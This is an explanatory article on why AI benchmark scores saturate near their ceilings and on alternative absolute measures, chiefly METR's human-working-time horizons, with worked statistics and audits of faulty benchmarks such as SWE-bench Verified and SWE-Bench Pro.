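# Benchmark saturation and absolute measures for comparing human and AI performance

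## How a test score becomes a measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models with one another and with people. Most benchmark scores are the percentage of tasks a model got right. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. The model gives a short answer to each problem, a program checks whether it exactly matches the stored answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that match.

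AI models have improved so fast that many now score close to 100% on tests their predecessors failed. Their scores can barely rise further, even if the models keep improving. Researchers have therefore proposed other scales, some in familiar units such as hours of work. Judging those proposals requires a few terms from measurement theory.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model might do well on GSM8K because it reasons well or because its training data contained very similar problems, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

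The evidence for construct validity is thin. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any such evidence for their own benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks on the same supposed subject rank the models alike. Among tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often agreed as well between subjects as within one. Perhaps these tests all measure one broad ability, which would make it easier to put models on a single scale but would also mean that the tests' names are misleading. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

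A score of 80% also means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the models. The group must be stated because schoolchildren and mathematics professors would set very different baselines on the same word problems. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of the articles. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, add that such baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. They also point out that a human baseline is not an upper limit. Two models can both exceed it and still differ clearly from each other.

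### Floors, ceilings and the logistic curve

The floor of a benchmark is the lowest score possible in practice. It is often 0%, but on a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25%. The ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, which is often below 100% because some answers in the answer key are wrong or ambiguous.

Differences between models disappear when their scores are near the bottom or top of a benchmark's scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Two far later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Epoch AI, the research group behind the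 paper, explains that a benchmark can compare models only while they score in its middle range, and that models now pass through that range quickly.

How much does a ceiling hide? Suppose for the moment that ability comes in units, and that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on x, its ability minus the difficulty of the task. A common choice for the link between the two is the logistic curve:

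chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The curve is S-shaped. It gives a 50% chance of success where ability equals difficulty, and flattens towards 0% far below that point and towards 100% far above it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, wherever on the curve the model starts, so two extra units multiply them by about 7.4.

Four models with abilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6 units would score 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.75% on a test where every question has difficulty zero. Each model is 2 units above the one before, but the gains in score are 38 points, 10 points and under 2 points. A reader who sees only the percentages would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

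Although the scores are close together, a careful reader can still see that the fourth model is much better than the third. On a test of 1,000 questions, the third makes 18 mistakes and the fourth only two or three. Errors in the answer key obscure this difference. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, and we assume for simplicity that no model ever matches a wrong answer by luck, each model loses 5% of the marks it deserved.

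| Ability (units) | Score with a perfect key | Mistakes per 1,000 questions | Score with 5% of the key wrong | Answers marked wrong per 1,000 | Ability inferred from the second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 47.5% | 525 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 119 | 83.7% | 163 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 18 | 93.3% | 67 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 2.5 | 94.8% | 52 | 2.9 |

The fourth model now has about 52 answers marked wrong, and 50 of those are the fault of the key. The last column shows what happens to someone who trusts the key and runs the logistic curve backwards. True steps of 2, 2 and 2 units come out as 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3. A model of unlimited ability would score 95%, which converts to 2.94 units, so everything above the fourth model, however good, has to fit into the last twentieth of a unit. (A model that scored 97% on this test would be no cause for celebration. It could only have got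 there by reproducing wrong answers, which suggests that it had memorised the key.)

Random error makes the models even harder to separate. The standard error of a score s on n questions, or the typical size of its random error, is about √(s(1−s)/n). With a perfect key and 1,000 questions, the gap between the third and fourth models is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, too large to attribute to luck. With the faulty key, it is about 1.4 times, which luck could plausibly explain. Comparing the two models question by question would recover some of the lost precision, because both lose marks on the same bad questions. But only 16% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score close together near the ceiling and statistics cannot separate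 them.

If anything, 5% is a low figure for the share of faulty questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) puts it at 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 69,168 questions from 15 benchmark sets. The auditors threw out 5.3% of the questions overall, ranging from 0.6% in the cleanest set to 18.2% in the worst. They checked only questions that at least one strong model had got wrong, so they would have missed any wrong stored answer that every model matched.

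Tests at the edge of expert knowledge can have many more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In programming, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks. The audited tasks were chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole set.

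A test item can be faulty even when its stored answer is correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a grader that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6·P/18, which is the same quantity. They also had physicists review CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. The physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped one, and the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Faults in a benchmark can therefore lower the highest score a model can reach, and a plateau at 61% would have looked like a limit of the model.

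### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The worked example assumed that ability comes in equal units, which people still dispute. The terms of the dispute come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) defined measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by how much you can change the numbers without losing information.

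An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1, the softest, to 10, the hardest, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. Any other increasing series of numbers would rank the minerals equally well.

An interval scale ranks things using steps of equal size. On the Celsius scale, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. But zero is set by convention at the freezing point of water, so ratios between Celsius temperatures are not meaningful. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C.

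A ratio scale adds a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. On it, the same two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the warmer one is 10% hotter. Running speed is also measured on a ratio scale. Someone who covers 100 metres in 20 seconds runs half as fast as someone who takes 10, whether speed is measured in metres per second or miles per hour.

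Common claims about AI need different scales. "Model A is better than model B" needs only order. "Progress is speeding up" compares the sizes of steps, so it needs an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. For the four models above, progress slows when measured in percentages, is steady in units of ability, and accelerates in odds, from 1 right answer for every wrong one to about 7, then 55, then 400. All three measures put the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the order which description of progress is right.

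A benchmark score is on a ratio scale as a count of right answers, since 20 right answers are twice 10, but as a measure of ability it is usually no more than ordinal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on AI metrics, gives the example of a maths test: someone who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Stevens took a similar view of intelligence tests, which he regarded as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He did not want to forbid psychologists from averaging such scores, because doing so often led to useful results, but he warned that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The same warning applies to an average over several benchmarks.

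Even a scale with equal steps might not measure the ability we care about. Running speed helps a footballer, and a stopwatch measures it on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer. This is a problem of construct validity, and changing the unit can't fix it.

### Four meanings of "absolute"

Physicists had a similar problem with thermometers in the 1840s. The standard instrument relied on the expansion of air, so the size of a degree depended on how air behaves. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed defining the degree so that an ideal heat engine would always get the same work from a unit of heat passing from one body to a body one degree colder. He called this scale absolute because it did not depend on the properties of any particular substance.

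Thomson's 1848 scale, the first "absolute" temperature scale, had an independent unit but no zero to count from. The point that the air thermometer marks as −273 degrees lay infinitely far down the scale. Only a later version had the zero that people now associate with Kelvin's name.

People who want an absolute measure of AI can mean several things. They may want a scale with no upper limit, so that a better model can always score higher. They may want a unit that doesn't depend on the test, as a metre doesn't depend on the ruler. Some want a true zero, so that it makes sense to say one model has twice as much ability as another. Many want people and machines on one scale, so that they can say how far apart the two are.

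A measure can have some of these properties without the others. The percentage of right answers on an exam has a true zero if it is treated only as a count of right answers, and both people and machines can sit the exam. But it can't exceed 100, and its unit is one question on that particular exam. A chess rating has no upper limit and can cover people and programs that play each other, but its zero is set by convention. Ho and colleagues built a scale from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It has no upper limit, but they chose to set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, and the scale doesn't include people. Running speed has all four properties, which makes it a tempting but misleading comparison for test scores.

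Stevens later used "absolute" in another sense, for a scale with a natural unit that cannot be changed, such as a count of separate objects. This definition is narrower than what most people want from a measure of AI. From here on, an absolute measure is one that can place both people and machines on the same scale, and whose unit does not depend on the particular test or on which models took it. A true zero and the lack of an upper limit are separate advantages, to check case by case.

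The candidates for an absolute measure are human working time, capability indexes fitted to many benchmarks, contest ratings, prediction error, difficulty scales, and results counted in their own units, such as moves, solved problems and money.

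## Why benchmark scores stop telling models apart

Scores on some benchmarks had nearly stopped rising when chatbots were still new. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The best system scored 91% in 2021, and a year later the record had risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers called this saturation, but disagreed on what the word meant. Some used it when models had matched people, others when models had reached a fixed limit, and others when models' scores were too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 text benchmarks for a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, based their definition on how close the scores are, which they quantified.

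### The saturation index

If the top models score alike but well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation. Stagnation can end, and their example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which models had similar scores until a breakthrough in how they work separated the scores again.

Their saturation index starts from the standard error, with one change. They replace the number of questions, n, with its square root, so that a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and work out the error of the difference between them:

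E = √( (s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)) / √n )

They then divide the gap between the two scores by this error to get a normalised spread, R, and convert R into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / E

S = e^(−R²)

S is 1 when the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at an S of 0.7 or more, and very high at 0.9 or more.

Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 93%. The two s(1−s) terms, 0.0475 and 0.0651, add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives an error of 3.4 points. The 2-point gap is 0.60 times the error, so R is 0.60, S is about 0.70, and the benchmark barely counts as highly saturated. If we divide by the full 10,000 instead, the error is ten times smaller, R is about 6, and S is practically zero, which means the same scores show no saturation.

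The formula uses the square root of the number of questions because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the raw numbers the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. This reason is practical, and sampling theory gives no reason to prefer a square root to some other reduction. The choice makes a large difference for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through. The last two columns show the results of their formula with the full number of questions and with every test counted as a single question.

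| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S as published | S with all questions counted | S with one question counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

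Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five bins, from very low to very high saturation. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin when they counted all the questions, and 23.3% did when they counted one question per test. Yet the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.88 to the original. Changing how many questions are counted multiplies each benchmark's R by a factor that depends only on the benchmark's size, so all the benchmarks move up or down together while the cut-offs between bins stay fixed. Akhtar and colleagues add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring bin, but with all questions counted, three of the five in the table would move by two bins or more.

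The index is therefore more trustworthy for saying which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for saying how many are saturated.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it doesn't measure whether models are near the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but the index alone can't distinguish it from MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

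### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

With the square root included, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for the newer benchmarks is perhaps more worrying, since it means that new benchmarks often saturate within two years.

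Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller error and therefore a lower S for the same scores. In the worked example, scores of 95% and 93% give an S of 0.70 on 10,000 questions but 0.89 on 1,000. Larger tests are still worth using because they can detect smaller differences.

Expert-built benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and a few, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the crowdsourced tests were older on average. Several popular remedies made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Even regular updates don't guarantee durability, as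 shown by LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, whose makers keep adding new questions.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping the test questions private. This would be surprising if true, because a model can't memorise questions that its developers never had. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether private tests last longer. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level, because 31 of the 60 benchmarks were unsaturated and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

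Akhtar and colleagues suspect that scores gradually converge because developers keep optimising their models against the same fixed targets. They acknowledge that their data can't confirm this.

### Ceilings made of broken tests

Sometimes scores flatten because the remaining questions are broken. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In each task, the model gets a description of a real bug and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its revised code satisfies hidden tests.

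OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI ran the audit described earlier to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, were found to be faulty.

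In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the description. One task required a program to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution failed if its function had any other name. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs. The remaining faults varied.

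If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be about 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score. The ceiling might be lower still, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one when OpenAI put the set together.

Models can exceed such a ceiling, but only in ways that make the score less meaningful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software the task involved. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact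 wording of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that in a second audit, AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

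If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%. Broken tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, which makes the benchmark's ceiling unclear.

Repairing faulty questions helps. When Epoch AI corrected the errors in FrontierMath, scores rose and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Errors that affect every model about equally barely change a ranking when the scores are far apart. They matter most near the top, where a few questions decide the order. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every coding leaderboard to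 publish its audits, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### The state of well-known benchmarks in 2026

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It includes only questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, even with access to the web. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking of 138 models and model settings dated 1 September 2026, lists the best at 95.45% and the fifth-best at 93.94%, a difference of three questions.

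Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives these scores an index of 0.97. The dispute over the square root hardly matters here, because the gap is only two-thirds of its standard error even with all 198 questions counted. Changing the tester can affect a score more than changing the model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.4% with Vals AI and 95.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a bigger gap than the one between first and third place in the Vals AI ranking. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

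The top score has still kept rising. LLM Reference, a site that collects Epoch AI's results, listed a top score of 96.4% in October 2026. Epoch AI once estimated that about 8% of the questions might be invalid, according to LabIndex, another collection of scores. We can't tell from the scores whether that estimate was too high or today's models are matching the stored answers to some of the invalid questions, perhaps because they have seen them before.

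MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, became saturated earlier. GPT-2 scored 6.9% on the original collection in 2021, and OpenAI's o3 reached 99.2% in 2025. Akhtar and colleagues note that contamination has affected this benchmark too, so some of the rise may come from memorization.

Scores can also cross most of a test's useful range in a single model release. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to track a large amount of information at once, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% where earlier models scored less than 40%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites this jump and concludes that the usual design for a reasoning test is obsolete. That design uses text-only questions with easily graded answers, and an expert can do the work in a few hours and still beat the models. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these features, for example by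 using pictures, longer projects, work that people must judge, or unsolved problems.

All of these take more time and money, so harder tests tend to be small. Artificial Analysis lists two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on computer tasks carried out through typed commands. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and version 4.0 has 66 harder ones. On 66 tasks, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant, unless researchers compare them task by task. A test can therefore be hard enough to leave room for higher scores but too small to tell the best models apart.

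### What a passed test cannot rule out

Saturation is sometimes good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, top scores may mean that models have mastered that ability. For example, a hospital that wants a model to convert drug doses between units needs a valid test and a model that passes it reliably, but doesn't need a harder test to rank the models that pass.

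Models can still miss questions on benchmarks they have mastered. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, though it is something of a trick question and people miss it too.

Dangerous abilities are different, because developers and governments want evidence that a model lacks them, and a test can provide that evidence only if the model fails. If a model gets all 200 questions wrong on a test where every question has difficulty zero on the logistic curve, we can be 95% confident that its ability is below −4.2 units, since a more able model would very probably have got at least one right. If it gets them all right, we can be equally confident that its ability is above 4.2 units, but the test sets no upper bound, so its ability could be 5 or 50.

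Suppose a developer reasons that a model must be able to solve certain laboratory problems before it can help build a weapon, and tests whether the model can solve them. As long as the model fails, the developer has a fairly strong argument for releasing it. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because building a weapon may take much more than solving those problems. The developer then needs a harder test that the model still fails.

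Broken tests can be worse than easy ones, because scores that stall on impossible tasks may falsely reassure readers. OpenAI uses coding results in its safety decisions and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the safety case for a model. Akhtar and colleagues argue that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because officials often can't replace tests as fast as they become outdated.

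A hard, sound test taken before release may not give a lasting upper bound on a model's ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that the bound fails if the model can get better at a task by practising it after release. Epoch AI tested for this by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and as of August 2026 the models had shown little or no improvement. The same article says that the evaluation group METR's time-horizon measure, which uses tasks timed on people, is also saturated.

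Developers therefore now rely on trials with experts, which take judgement to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a trial that Anthropic ran before deciding that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. In the scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

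The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike a percentage, this estimate can keep growing. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know how high the numbers would have to go to cross the threshold, and doubted that such trials would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

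## Human working time as the unit

The graders in Anthropic's biology trial gave their estimate in working days. In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced a general measure based on human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and worked out how a model's success depends on how long the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model should complete at a stated rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

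### How METR computes a time horizon

METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (short software actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
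| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a training script run faster without changing its behaviour |

METR wrote the very short SWAA tasks for this study so that it could place GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the scale, since both models fail every task that takes a person more than a minute. All 170 tasks in the study are self-contained, and a program scores each one.

People made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the two collections of longer tasks, METR used contractors averaging about five years' experience. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR's staff did the SWAA tasks in an app that could time choices lasting only a second or two.

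METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR chose the geometric mean because people's times differ by ratios more than by fixed amounts, and because it predicts models' success better. For RE-Bench, the contractors instead had a fixed eight hours, and the average score they reached in about that time became the pass mark for models. METR had no usable timings for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

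These lengths are rough. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left out the failures. This was partly justified, since contractors often gave up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But it means that a task most people fail counts as a one-hour task if one lucky person finishes it in an hour. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

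Each model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR then fitted the logistic curve described earlier to each model's results, with x given by:

x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h serves as the model's ability, and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. METR fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that ten crossword puzzles don't count ten times as much as one unusual task.

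Test designers usually use item response theory to estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together from the results. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so a model's time horizon doesn't change when other models take the test.

### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have these chances:

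| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so x must be the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about 5, so the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of four hours, or about 48 minutes.

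Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A revised version of the paper reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The same arithmetic gives the four-hour model a 99% horizon of just over a minute, but METR doesn't publish figures for such high success rates. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

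Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because the curve has only two parameters, h and β, to fit a model's results at every task length. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell because removing the failures on very easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

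Other curves that METR tried raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss uses a statistical model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Because these estimates differ so much, an 80% horizon is only a rough guide to reliability.

### Common misreadings

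The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, not the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model also does not succeed at every task below its horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as based on the longest task a model can complete. This is misleading, because the model with a four-hour horizon in the table would fail almost a quarter of one-hour tasks and pass about a third of eight-hour ones. For work where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot, Kwa thinks a model may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before it is worth using, and its 50% horizon gives little idea of which tasks it can do that reliably.

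A model's 50% success rate is an average over tasks it always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks on which its results vary. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

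The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Finally, the human times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a few real issues from one of METR's software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, the simplest issue for maintainers took them less than five minutes, but it took a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed it in all 30 or so attempts. So a two-hour horizon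 is closer to two hours of a new contractor's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

### The 2025 results and the appeal of the unit

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had reached 39 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 minutes. The horizon had grown about 1,800-fold in six years, or nearly 11 doublings. A trend line through all the leading models gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised paper added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days. METR (2026) enlarged the task set and again found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

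The trend was more certain than any single horizon. Horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but if METR had picked unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon would have been shorter and the slope would have barely changed. The slope also matters more for forecasts. If every horizon were really half as long, models would reach any given length about seven months later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would double. METR originally projected that models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

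The 2024 and 2025 models seemed to be improving faster than the long-run trend, but the evidence was thin. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing.

People can understand a result like "two hours of skilled work" without knowing anything about the tasks, which isn't true of "80% on GPQA Diamond". In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes human time as a common currency for comparing very different kinds of tasks. Human time also has a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one, but this doesn't establish whether doubling the horizon always requires the same gain in ability.

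The scale has no built-in maximum. If a model could do tasks of any length at the required success rate, its horizon would be infinite. In practice, METR's supply of long tasks limits what it can measure.

A simple model of failure shows how a horizon can keep growing while a percentage barely moves. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that a model has the same small chance ε of failing each one, and that one failure ruins the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the number of steps the model can complete with probability q:

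n = log(q) / log(1 − ε)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If it improves to 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. This improvement would raise its score on a test of single steps by half a point, probably too little to notice, but it doubles the number of consecutive steps the model can complete half the time.

If every step were equally risky, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (22 steps versus 69), but METR measured it at a quarter to a sixth. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which makes the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

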